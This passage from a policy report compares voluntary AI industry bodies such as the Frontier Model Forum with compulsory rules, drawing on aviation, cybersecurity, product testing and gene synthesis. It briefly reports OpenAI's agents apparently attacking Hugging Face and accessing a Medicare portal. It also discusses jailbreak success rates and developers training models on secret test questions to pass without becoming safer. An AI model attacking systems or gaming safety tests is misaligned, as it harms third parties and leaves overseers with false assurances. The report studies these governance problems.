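The safety argument for this work is that a copy may lack the original's safeguards, such as its refusal to help someone create a deadly pathogen. Most Chinese developers also release their models for anyone to download, after which nobody can withdraw them. The commercial argument is that cheap copies take customers. According to an unnamed person familiar with the findings, US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The three companies had not shown how much of China's progress depends on such distillation.

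Both motives are probably real, but the commercial one seems stronger. If a Chinese company copied a model and kept every safeguard, the American developers would still lose sales and want to stop it. Distillation arguably fits the agreement's category of threats, since it can involve unauthorised access. But recipients may use shared information only for safety and security, and a company that used a rival's warning mainly to protect its revenue would be stretching that rule.

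The commercial motive to prevent copying could nonetheless help the Forum last. It doesn't depend on the threat of regulation, so it wouldn't disappear when a law passed. The American laws on AI incidents also don't require developers to report copying. Engineers who meet to discuss copying might also find it easier to tell each other about jailbreaks.

The drawback is antitrust law. Competition authorities look for cooperation among leading companies against cheaper competitors, even when the cooperation is legitimate. People familiar with the effort told the newspaper that uncertainty about antitrust guidance was limiting what the companies shared. Two months earlier, the Forum had said that its legal arrangements ensured antitrust compliance. Perhaps those arrangements work well for sharing information about jailbreaks and less well for information about customers and competitors.

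### Fifty years of voluntary reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited voluntary reports the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began to collect the reports instead. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends an account to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts there may call the person for details. They return the part of the form with the person's name, remove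 anything else that could identify the person, and add the account to a public database. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever can fix it.

The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was unintentional and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

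This system has always run alongside compulsory reporting. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. The voluntary system collects reports of the much larger number of events that ended without serious harm, such as a misheard altitude that a controller corrected in time.

Two later programmes involved the airlines. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, which began in 1997, employees send safety reports to a committee with one representative each from the airline, the FAA and usually the union. If the committee accepts a report, it recommends training or another remedy instead of punishment. The second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, has pooled data from many airlines since 2007. The non-profit MITRE holds the employee reports and flight-recorder data that airlines contribute.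 An airline can compare its rate of poorly controlled landings with the average for all members but can't look up a named competitor. By the mid-2010s, member airlines operated nearly all US airline flights.

In January 2015 the FAA required airlines to run safety management systems and gave them until March 2018 to comply fully. Each airline had to look for hazards, assess the risks and check that its remedies worked. It also had to give employees a confidential way to report problems, which many airlines already did voluntarily. The mandate therefore overlapped with existing voluntary work far more than California's AI law does.

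The voluntary programmes continued. The FAA accepted them as a way to meet the reporting requirement, much as the NRC accepted INPO's accreditation. It also left the pooled data programme voluntary. Airlines now had to collect and analyse hazard reports anyway, so they could contribute them to the pool with little extra work.

NASA's system received about 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s, 90,000 a year in the mid-2010s and 100,000 in 2019, before the pandemic reduced the number of flights. Voluntary reporting did not fall after the 2015 mandate, but the mandate can't account for much of the rise, because most of it came earlier. Many airlines had also begun to forward their employees' reports to NASA electronically, which raises the count even if pilots are no more candid. A fairer test would compare reports from airline crews with reports from private pilots, whom the mandate did not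 cover.

Fear of punishment has done more visible damage to voluntary sharing than regulation has. In 2008 the reporting programme for American Airlines' pilots lapsed because the airline and the union couldn't agree on how far it should protect pilots from discipline, though they later revived it. Similar disputes interrupted programmes at other airlines. The law had not changed and the FAA still wanted the reports, but pilots no longer trusted their employer with them.

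Even a healthy reporting system can fail to prevent an accident. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board examined voluntary reports and FAA data for 2011 to 2024 and found that helicopters had set off collision alarms in airliners near the airport at least once a month. People had reported the hazard for years, but nobody with the power to move the helicopter route had moved it.

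The aviation programmes also depend heavily on reports from individuals. A pilot gains personal protection by sending NASA a report, and the airline can't stop them. An AI developer decides as a company what to tell its rivals, and its lawyers may see no benefit in telling them anything. The pooled data programme is a closer parallel, because airlines choose to join it. But it mostly produces trend statistics, which can take months to compile, while AI developers need to hear about a new jailbreak within hours or days.

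### Cybersecurity's mandate has not started

Cybersecurity is closer to AI in speed and subject. Since the late 1990s, American companies have exchanged warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, most of which serve a single industry. A bank that finds malicious software sends its centre the file's digital fingerprint or the internet address the software contacts. The centre passes this to other banks, usually without naming the victim, so they can block the attack before it reaches them.

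The federal government runs a parallel service called Automated Indicator Sharing. A company signs an agreement and connects a server, which then automatically exchanges technical signs of attack with the government's system. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) notes that most of the information comes from government agencies, though companies can also contribute.

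Congress added a mandate in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Companies in 16 sectors, including energy, banking and information technology, would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The rule proposed in 2024 would apply to about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

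These duties still don't apply, more than four years after the Act became law. They depend on a rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that the agency missed a legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026. CISA also missed its next target, September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) estimates that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

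Once CISA's reporting rule takes effect, it will be a stronger test than California's AI law of whether compulsory reporting crowds out voluntary sharing. CISA plans to analyse the reports and share what it learns with other companies, so they could get from the government some of the information they now get from sharing centres. Economic theory predicts that they would then contribute less to those centres.

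Three things should limit the effect. Companies have up to 72 hours to report, and CISA needs more time to study what it receives, whereas a sharing centre can send a warning the same day. The mandate covers only substantial incidents, so it will miss most of the attacks that companies block, which are often the most useful to share. CISA had also lost about a third of its staff by early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, so it may struggle to turn reports into warnings.

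The Congressional Research Service expects the reporting law and voluntary sharing to complement each other, and it draws the same distinction between them as the Forum does. This is a reasonable reading of what the two laws are for, but companies with limited security staff might still put compulsory reporting first and neglect voluntary sharing.

Because the rule will generally exempt small businesses, researchers could test this by comparing contributions to sharing centres from companies just above the size limit with those from companies just below it. If contributions fell only among the larger companies, the mandate would be the likely cause.

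Government support can also end for reasons unrelated to a mandate. CyberScoop reported that two centres serving state and local governments lost federal funding during the first year of President Trump's second term. A centre funded by members' dues avoids that risk, although its members can leave.

### When the legal protection lapsed

Companies that share warnings about cyberattacks have had unusually strong legal protection since Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exchanging signs of an attack or methods of defence does not violate antitrust law, and companies that follow the act's rules are protected from lawsuits over it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). If they send the information to the federal government, regulators can't use it against them and the public can't obtain it through a records request. Before sharing, companies must remove personal details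 that the recipients don't need.

The law appears to have made sharing groups much easier to set up. Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told a conference in October 2025 that such groups used to spend months, and sometimes years, debating antitrust and privacy terms. After 2015, he said, they mostly finished in days (Inside Cybersecurity).

The protection expired on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it on 12 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* (2025), so American companies went without it for about six weeks. The lapse should have been a useful test, because companies would have shared much less in October than in September if legal protection matters as much to sharing as they claim.

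The reports conflict. In CyberScoop's *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025), Michael Centrella, head of public policy at the security company SecurityScorecard, wrote that the volume of attack indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%, and that several sharing centres were sending alerts 24 to 48 hours late. But he attributed the 70% figure only to "preliminary data" from unnamed industry groups and federal partners, and he was arguing for the law's renewal.

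About a month into the lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that sharing between government and industry was "holding steady". The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025) quotes him crediting the agency's reputation, an explanation that flatters his own agency. His statement still deserves some weight, because he wanted Congress to renew the law for ten years and a large fall in sharing would have helped his case.

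According to Roll Call, Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that share intelligence, had noticed no change either, though he said he wouldn't have expected one so soon. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) concluded in January that the lapse seemed to have had a limited effect.

The evidence, on balance, suggests a small effect, though nobody has published a proper measurement. Centrella's figure could be accurate but misleading, because the lapse began at the same time as a government shutdown, which disrupts agencies' work whatever the law says about sharing. The volume of indicators can also change for administrative reasons. According to the American Security Project, sharing through the government's automated service fell by 96% between 2020 and 2022, while the law was fully in force, because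 one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns.

A small effect would not prove that companies can do without legal protection, because many of them expected it to return. In SC Media's *Information sharing under CISA 2015 in limbo after government shuts down*, Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, a company that fights ransomware, said the company would keep sharing as though the law still applied, in anticipation of a renewal. Congress did renew the law in February 2026, after a second brief lapse, with effect from the original expiry date, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports. Any effect therefore reflects how companies behave during a gap they expect Congress to close. Lawyers would probably have been more cautious if Congress had repealed the protection for good.

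Existing relationships probably helped too. Companies that had exchanged warnings for ten years still had their contracts, software and trusted colleagues after 1 October. A new group would have faced the legal risk without any of these. The protection may matter mostly for getting sharing started, as Schwartz's account suggests. If so, a short lapse would show little of its value.

Congress has still not passed a long-term renewal. A temporary spending law passed in September 2026 keeps the protection in force until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill when 35 business associations wrote in support of the extension on 1 November (MeriTalk, 2026, *Industry Coalition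 Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked earlier attempts at a long-term renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech.

### Does the protection cover AI?

The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2015 law doesn't specifically address AI. Its protection applies to information about cyber threats, which covers some of what the Forum's members share much better than the rest. If hackers tried to steal a model's weights, the addresses they used would be an ordinary cyber threat indicator. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus is harder to classify, because nobody has broken into a computer. A developer's discovery that its own unreleased model is unexpectedly good at biology fits the law worst.

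This may be why the Forum's agreement took a year to negotiate while cybersecurity groups, by Schwartz's account, needed only days. Or it may have taken longer because the companies were direct competitors, had no earlier agreement to copy, and had to decide what to share as well as whether sharing it was legal.

The defence bill would add a definition of AI to the law. That would help most with attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them, but it might not help at all with warnings about biological capabilities. AI developers would need broader wording to be sure the law protected everything in their agreement.

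They also have no clear protection against regulators using what they share only with each other. The ban on regulatory use that Davis Wright Tremaine describes applies to information companies send to the federal government. In the hypothetical five-company consortium, a gap like this was enough to make members leave after incident reporting became compulsory.

The government has its own reasons to fix this. The Treasury Department has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, where companies and agencies work together to find and patch software vulnerabilities as AI makes them easier to exploit. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 protections. The groups were lobbying for renewal, but they attributed this view to the administration.

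### Who heard about two OpenAI incidents

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. The public first heard about it from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI published that report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published theirs the same day.

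In the Australian case, Prime Minister Albanese announced a policy on 10 November, about five months after the OpenAI agent accessed the Medicare portal in June. The government could have known about the incident well before the announcement, so this interval does not show how long OpenAI took to tell the government.

These public dates also don't show whether OpenAI used a private channel in either case. A warning to the Forum's other members would be confidential, and a report to California would be exempt from public-records requests. A company could therefore use both channels promptly without the public knowing.

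## Who runs shared evaluation tools once testing is compulsory?

A shared safety test is expensive to build and must be kept secret and accurate for years, whereas warning a rival about a jailbreak takes little effort. European law already requires developers to test their most capable models, but it doesn't specify which test to use. If regulators start to treat some tests as official, whoever runs those tests will influence which models reach the market.

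### Why a shared test is hard to govern

Free riding is the obvious difficulty. Suppose a test costs $5 million to build and would be worth $2 million to each of six developers. Together they would gain $12 million, but none would pay for it alone.

A test also loses its value if its questions leak. AI models are trained on text, much of it from the internet, and one trained on the questions and answers can score well from memory. Keeping the questions secret prevents this but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the test is any good. Whoever pays for the test may also want to see the questions or influence what it measures.

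The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight design principles that were common among the arrangements that lasted. Seven are useful for judging a shared test:

- **Clear boundaries.** People know what the resource includes and who may use it.
- **Matching costs and benefits.** Those who gain more from the resource contribute more to it.
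- **A say for users.** People affected by the rules can help change them.
- **Monitoring.** Someone answerable to the users checks the resource and how people treat it.
- **Graduated penalties.** A first or minor offence brings a mild penalty, and repeated or serious ones bring harsher penalties.
- **Cheap dispute settlement.** Users can resolve arguments quickly and locally.
- **Freedom to organise.** The government lets users make their own rules.

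The comparison with a fishery is imperfect because a thousand companies can take the same test without harming it, provided nobody learns the questions, whereas one boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the others. Fishermen also suffer if they ruin their fishery, but when a safety test is too easy, most of the harm falls on the public, and developers may be happy with the test. A test could therefore satisfy every principle despite being too easy.

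### AILuminate and its hidden questions

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a harmful request. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its first full version, which has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime and privacy. Half are practice prompts that developers can request, and a tenth of these are public. MLCommons keeps the other half secret and uses them to run the official test itself. It also has reserve prompts that it can swap in to check whether a model has merely adapted to the old ones.

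These boundaries are good but have some gaps. Three outside suppliers wrote most of the prompts, under contracts that stop them from licensing the same material to others. But MLCommons did not search the web for copies, according to its own list of safeguards. That list later grew into a general method for scoring how benchmarks fail, which *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) applies to AILuminate and other benchmarks.

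A group of AI models grades the answers. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models, because a developer could use them to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe system. Most grades depend on a comparison:

**relative score = model's percentage of harmful answers ÷ reference system's percentage**

The reference model is the worse of the two best-scoring small models whose weights are relatively open. If 2% of the reference model's answers are harmful, a model with 1% or less is graded "Very Good", one with less than 3% is "Good", and one with 6% or more is "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, at 0.1%. A model's grade can therefore fall because other companies' models have improved. Relative grades suit buyers comparing products, but a company facing a legal requirement needs to know in advance what score it must reach. The graders also tend to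 mark safe answers as harmful, and the margin of error can span more than one grade.

MLCommons is a 501(c)(6) body like the Frontier Model Forum, but its board includes academics and small companies, and anyone could join the group that designed AILuminate. AILuminate relies on volunteers and sponsors, and MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* appeals for more of both. Sponsors could choose to have their models included in the first published results, but MLCommons also included models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in them.

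Employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped develop the benchmark. This is a strength by Ostrom's standard, because the users have a say, but it would be a conflict of interest if the benchmark became a legal test, since companies would be helping to write a test they have to take.

MLCommons monitors developers through technical checks and the developers' own declarations. It can correct misleading claims, restrict the use of its trademarks or ban a system permanently. The penalties are only partly graduated, because even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban.

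AILuminate's scope is a bigger limitation than its governance. Each test is a single prompt and reply, with no expert attacker trying again after a refusal. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. MLCommons has drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark but warned that its error rates were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions, so the draft was not ready to be used to decide whether a model may legally be sold.

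### Tools that governments run

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. Inspect sends questions or tasks to a model, gives it tools such as a web browser if the task requires them, and scores the results. Anyone can use or change the code for free. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, switched from its own software to Inspect.

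Free riding does little harm to Inspect, because the software contains no secret questions and its users can report faults and contribute tests. If the British government stopped paying for it, others could legally continue the work but would need money to maintain it. Even if two testers both use Inspect, they can reach different verdicts on the same model if they ask it different questions.

The US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test models before release, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). It later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026)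 covers the order as it applied to NASA.

CAISSI's first benchmark with Scale AI is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose the subject and Scale supplied expertise in building tests. Scale kept the questions private and tested about 30 models on them. The models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous.

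DualChem is not fully independent of the companies it covers. Scale built it for the government to use on AI developers, and Meta, itself an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. There is no evidence that Meta influenced DualChem, but a test with legal force would need a rule about such ties.

CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. The consortium grew from about 200 members in 2024 to about 280, but NIST had published no record of its meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, widened its scope to AI innovation and adoption, and set up six task groups. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which implies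 that they had largely stopped.

Members might have done useful work in private, but from outside, the consortium looked much like one that survived in name only. Members also have limited say, since NIST selects them, requires them to sign a research agreement and alone decides who joins any national-security work, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*. A government institute reduces industry's influence, but a new administration can change the institute's priorities.

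### When a developer owns the questions

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how funding can undermine confidence in a test. The research organisation Epoch AI built it, and OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned those problems and had access to their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.

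Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about the arrangement. In a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems.

OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, far above earlier models. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the figure but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the withheld problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power, and the set of problems had changed,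 so the gap isn't evidence of cheating.

Epoch had approached several possible funders and might never have built the test without OpenAI's money. Taking that money was part of the problem, but the worse mistakes were letting a company under test own the questions and see most of the answers, and hiding this from contributors. Epoch promised to disclose sponsorship and data access in future. A test required by law would need stricter terms, with a written ban on training on the questions and a set of questions that no developer could see.

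### Tests need repairs

Even an independent test becomes less reliable if nobody maintains it. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main measures of AI coding ability, contains 500 real faults in open-source software. A model writes a fix for each, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI helped select the faults in 2024, after programmers reviewed them for quality.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the full benchmark, before counting any faults in the other 362 problems. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training, so a model that remembered the expected fix could pass where a model with a different but correct fix failed.

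OpenAI had an interest in this finding, since a company looks better if the test is to blame for its failures. But Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also rated the benchmark flawed that September. In June 2026 Epoch revised its own benchmark, FrontierMath, to address errors in 42% of the problems. Within about three months a model had solved nearly all of the hardest tier, so that tier could no longer distinguish between the best models.

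Maintaining a test attracts less money than launching one because sponsors get little publicity for correcting old questions. In a voluntary system, developers can switch from a broken test to another, but they can't if the law requires the broken one.

### What changes when passing has legal value

A mandate increases demand for tests, which could solve the funding problem. In the invented example, suppose a law raised the test's value to each developer from $2 million to $6 million. Any one developer would then gain by paying the full $5 million cost. But that developer might also want to own the questions, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

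Compulsory testing would also increase the reward for cheating. Suppose a company could train its model to do well on the official test without making it safer, at a cost of $1 million. If a better grade brought in only $500,000 of extra sales, cheating would lose money. If the company needed to pass to release a product worth $100 million, cheating would pay even if half its attempts failed. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a strong reason to influence it.

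If developers have more reason to cheat, the penalty for cheating needs to be harsher, but a voluntary body may struggle to impose harsh penalties. Today a developer banned from AILuminate loses some publicity. If AILuminate were the only official test, a ban could keep the developer out of a market, and the developer would probably sue. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media closed two days after X sued, and an American court made FINRA wait for its regulator's review before expelling a member. An official tester would need a formal appeals process and enough money to defend its decisions.

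Someone also has to choose the official test. MLCommons developed AILuminate without a public comment period, which Ghosh and colleagues list as a limitation. A regulator would normally have to consult before giving a test legal force. Naming a particular version in law would also be risky, because companies could end up legally bound to use one that MLCommons has retired. MLCommons requires anyone who publishes results from a retired version to label them obsolete and unfit for safety decisions. A law could instead name the body that chooses the test and set how often that body must review it.

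### How Underwriters Laboratories lost its privilege

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), founded in 1894, tested electrical products for the insurance industry long before the US government required such tests. In the 1970s, the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) accepted workplace equipment approved by a nationally recognised laboratory "such as, but not limited to" UL and Factory Mutual. Rival laboratories had to prove that they were comparable to UL. In Compliance Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* describes how a smaller firm, MET Laboratories, challenged UL's position.

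OSHA later admitted that its rules had required, or implied, that only these two laboratories could certify products. Other laboratories complained of lost business. In April 1988 OSHA opened the work to any laboratory that met its conditions. *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (OSHA, 1999) requires a laboratory to have suitable equipment and trained staff, to be completely independent of manufacturers and the employers who use the products, and to handle complaints properly. OSHA visits the laboratory, invites public comment, grants recognition for five years at a time and audits the laboratory afterwards.

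UL stayed in business after losing its privileged position. OSHA notices from 2019 show that UL won approval for further work alongside MET and the German-owned TÜV Rheinland, and UL's commercial arm had revenue of about $2.9 billion in 2024. Much of that revenue comes from other countries and services, so it doesn't measure the effect of the 1988 rule. But the case is good evidence that a private tester can survive losing a legal advantage if the law still creates customers for its work.

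Standards organisations, not OSHA, write the tests, and UL was one of them, according to *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) by Intertek, a rival laboratory of UL. Common standards limit the damage if a manufacturer shops around for a lenient laboratory. They also let a laboratory that writes standards keep its influence over what everyone tests after it loses its monopoly on testing.

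Competing laboratories would find AI harder to test than plugs. A laboratory can publish its method for testing a plug, because a manufacturer that designs a plug to pass has usually made a safer plug. But an AI developer that knows the questions could train its model to give the right answers without making it safer. The questions would therefore have to stay secret, and giving them to ten laboratories would create ten places from which they could leak. AI models also change more often than plugs, so testers would need to check that the model on sale was still the one they had tested, much as OSHA requires laboratories to inspect factories after certification.

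### A screening consortium that asked for a law

A customer might use made-to-order DNA to build a deadly virus. In 2009, leading firms that make it formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way to screen orders and customers. The members set the rules and apply them to their own sales.

The consortium doesn't cover the whole industry, so a customer whom a member refuses can try a company that doesn't screen. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reports that the consortium has long called for rules covering everyone, and that recent tests found several American companies willing to ship fragments of dangerous viruses without asking questions.

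Gene synthesis screening is still not compulsory in the United States. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the White House science office to add enforcement to a 2024 framework and to plan for screening where there is no federal funding, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require every provider to screen (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The bill had not passed when The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argued for it. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

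Under the bill, the government would replace the consortium in deciding which sequences are dangerous and what counts as adequate screening. Officials would keep a list of dangerous sequences and set up a system, with audits, for checking providers' screening. A company could face penalties of up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The consortium could still help its members deal with ambiguous orders and suggest changes to the rules.

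Members may accept that loss because the law would cost their rivals more. Many leading American firms already follow the bill's standards, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026). Such rules could favour large firms, but Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) argue in *Competitive Compliance* that uniform standards would prevent regulatory capture, and they expect the costs to be modest. AI developers might likewise accept a compulsory test based on one they already pass, because it would cost their rivals more.

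### Three ways to run an official test

If the planned AI standards body doesn't test models itself, either a government institute could do the testing or approved private testers could compete for the work.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, might seek approval. On 1 December 2026 it launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public tests itself, controls the findings and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. But AI labs also hire it for private evaluations, and it developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes AI models as well as chips. Under a rule as strict as OSHA's, regulators might allow the fees from labs, since manufacturers also pay for electrical testing, but would probably question Nvidia's role.

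| | Industry body | Government institute | Competing approved testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | MLCommons | CAISSI | OSHA's recognised laboratories |
| Usual source of money | Sponsors and members | Taxpayers | Companies under test |
| Main advantage | Up-to-date technical knowledge | Fewer commercial ties, and access to secret intelligence | More capacity, and no single gatekeeper |
| Main danger | Companies influence their own test | Staff shortages and changing political priorities | Leniency to attract customers, and more leaks |
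| Upkeep | Depends on continued sponsorship | Depends on the budget | Needs a separate body to maintain the test |

None of the three seems safe to trust with the whole job. It might be better to divide the work, as electrical safety does. A government institute would choose the official test after public consultation and keep the secret questions. Approved testers would run the test on the institute's computers without copying the questions, and an industry body would propose new questions and help maintain the software. A fee on each test could pay for repairs. If developers took 40 official tests a year at $50,000 each, the maintainers would have $2 million a year that didn't depend on any one sponsor.

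Dividing the work would slow it down, and AI tests can become obsolete within months. The division would also leave an industry body with less power than running the official test itself. But members would still have a reason to fund the body, because engineers who build AI models will often notice a broken or outdated test question before a regulator does.

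## What have AI developers' voluntary bodies done as binding rules arrived?

The Frontier Model Forum has kept the same six members since the first legal duties on AI developers began. Three of them are planning a second industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and developers have also signed new voluntary agreements with governments. Regulation may have encouraged this new voluntary activity, an effect known as crowding in, but most of the activity started months after the duties did, and other events explain it at least as well.

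### The Forum before and after the EU duties

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, so the table divides the Forum's record at that date.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Six (June 2025) | The same six (June 2026) |
| Annual revenue | $3 million (fiscal 2025) | Not public |
| Staff | One employee on the tax return for the year to June 2024 | Not public |
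| Issue briefs, technical reports and research updates | 11 in the previous 12 months | 9 in the next 12 months |
| Comments to US agencies | 3 in the previous 12 months | 2 in the next 12 months |
| Research grants | $4 million to 12 recipients | A little over $5.2 million to 11 recipients |

The Frontier Model Forum's stable membership is better evidence of commitment than it used to be. If the three-year funding commitment bound the four founders from the launch in July 2023, it expired in July 2026. Executives from all four founders, and from Amazon, still endorsed the jailbreak ratings that the Forum released that autumn.

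The budget figures can't show any effect of the duties. The Forum's tax year ends in June, so fiscal 2025 and the rise in revenue from $2 million to $3 million almost certainly came before the duties began. The Forum also doesn't publish what each member pays or how many warnings each one sends.

The number of Frontier Model Forum publications fell slightly, from 11 to 9, after the duties began on 2 August 2025. One of the nine came out on 4 August, so it must have been written before the duties began. Counting it with the earlier publications would make the totals 12 and 8. But the number rose after California's duties began in January 2026. The Forum lists eight publications for January to July 2026, compared with seven for the same months of 2025, so the direction of the change depends on the starting date.

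The subjects of the Frontier Model Forum's publications changed more than their number did. Three titles in the earlier year were about safety frameworks, compared with one in the later year. The newer publications cover the security of AI agents, unauthorised distillation, nuclear security and whether developers can monitor a model's written reasoning. Crowding out would produce a shift away from frameworks, since they are the part of the Forum's writing that the law overlaps with most. But the Forum had just finished four technical reports on putting frameworks into practice, and may have had less left to write about them. AI agents had also become a more urgent problem.

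The second round of grants was planned before the duties began but awarded afterward. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and received more than 100. The winners included Apollo Research, which is building tools to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and the University of Illinois, which is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that can use computers.

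The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund had not held a third grant round by August 2026. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money is reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems. The Forum has described the fund as a $12 million initiative, and the first two rounds cost about $9.2 million, so no more than about $2.8 million should be left. Unless the companies or philanthropists add money, the Forum's grants will shrink regardless of regulation.

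### Who signed the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included about two dozen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere of Canada and Mistral of France. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest of the Code as harmful to innovation.

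Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories either.

A company that signs the Code makes its promises to a regulator without joining a consortium. But the safety chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework and sets out what it should contain. Five of the Forum's six members therefore already share a detailed text on the subject, so they have less reason to pay the Forum to write another. The Code may displace more of the Forum's work than the AI Act itself, whose wording is much more general.

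### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

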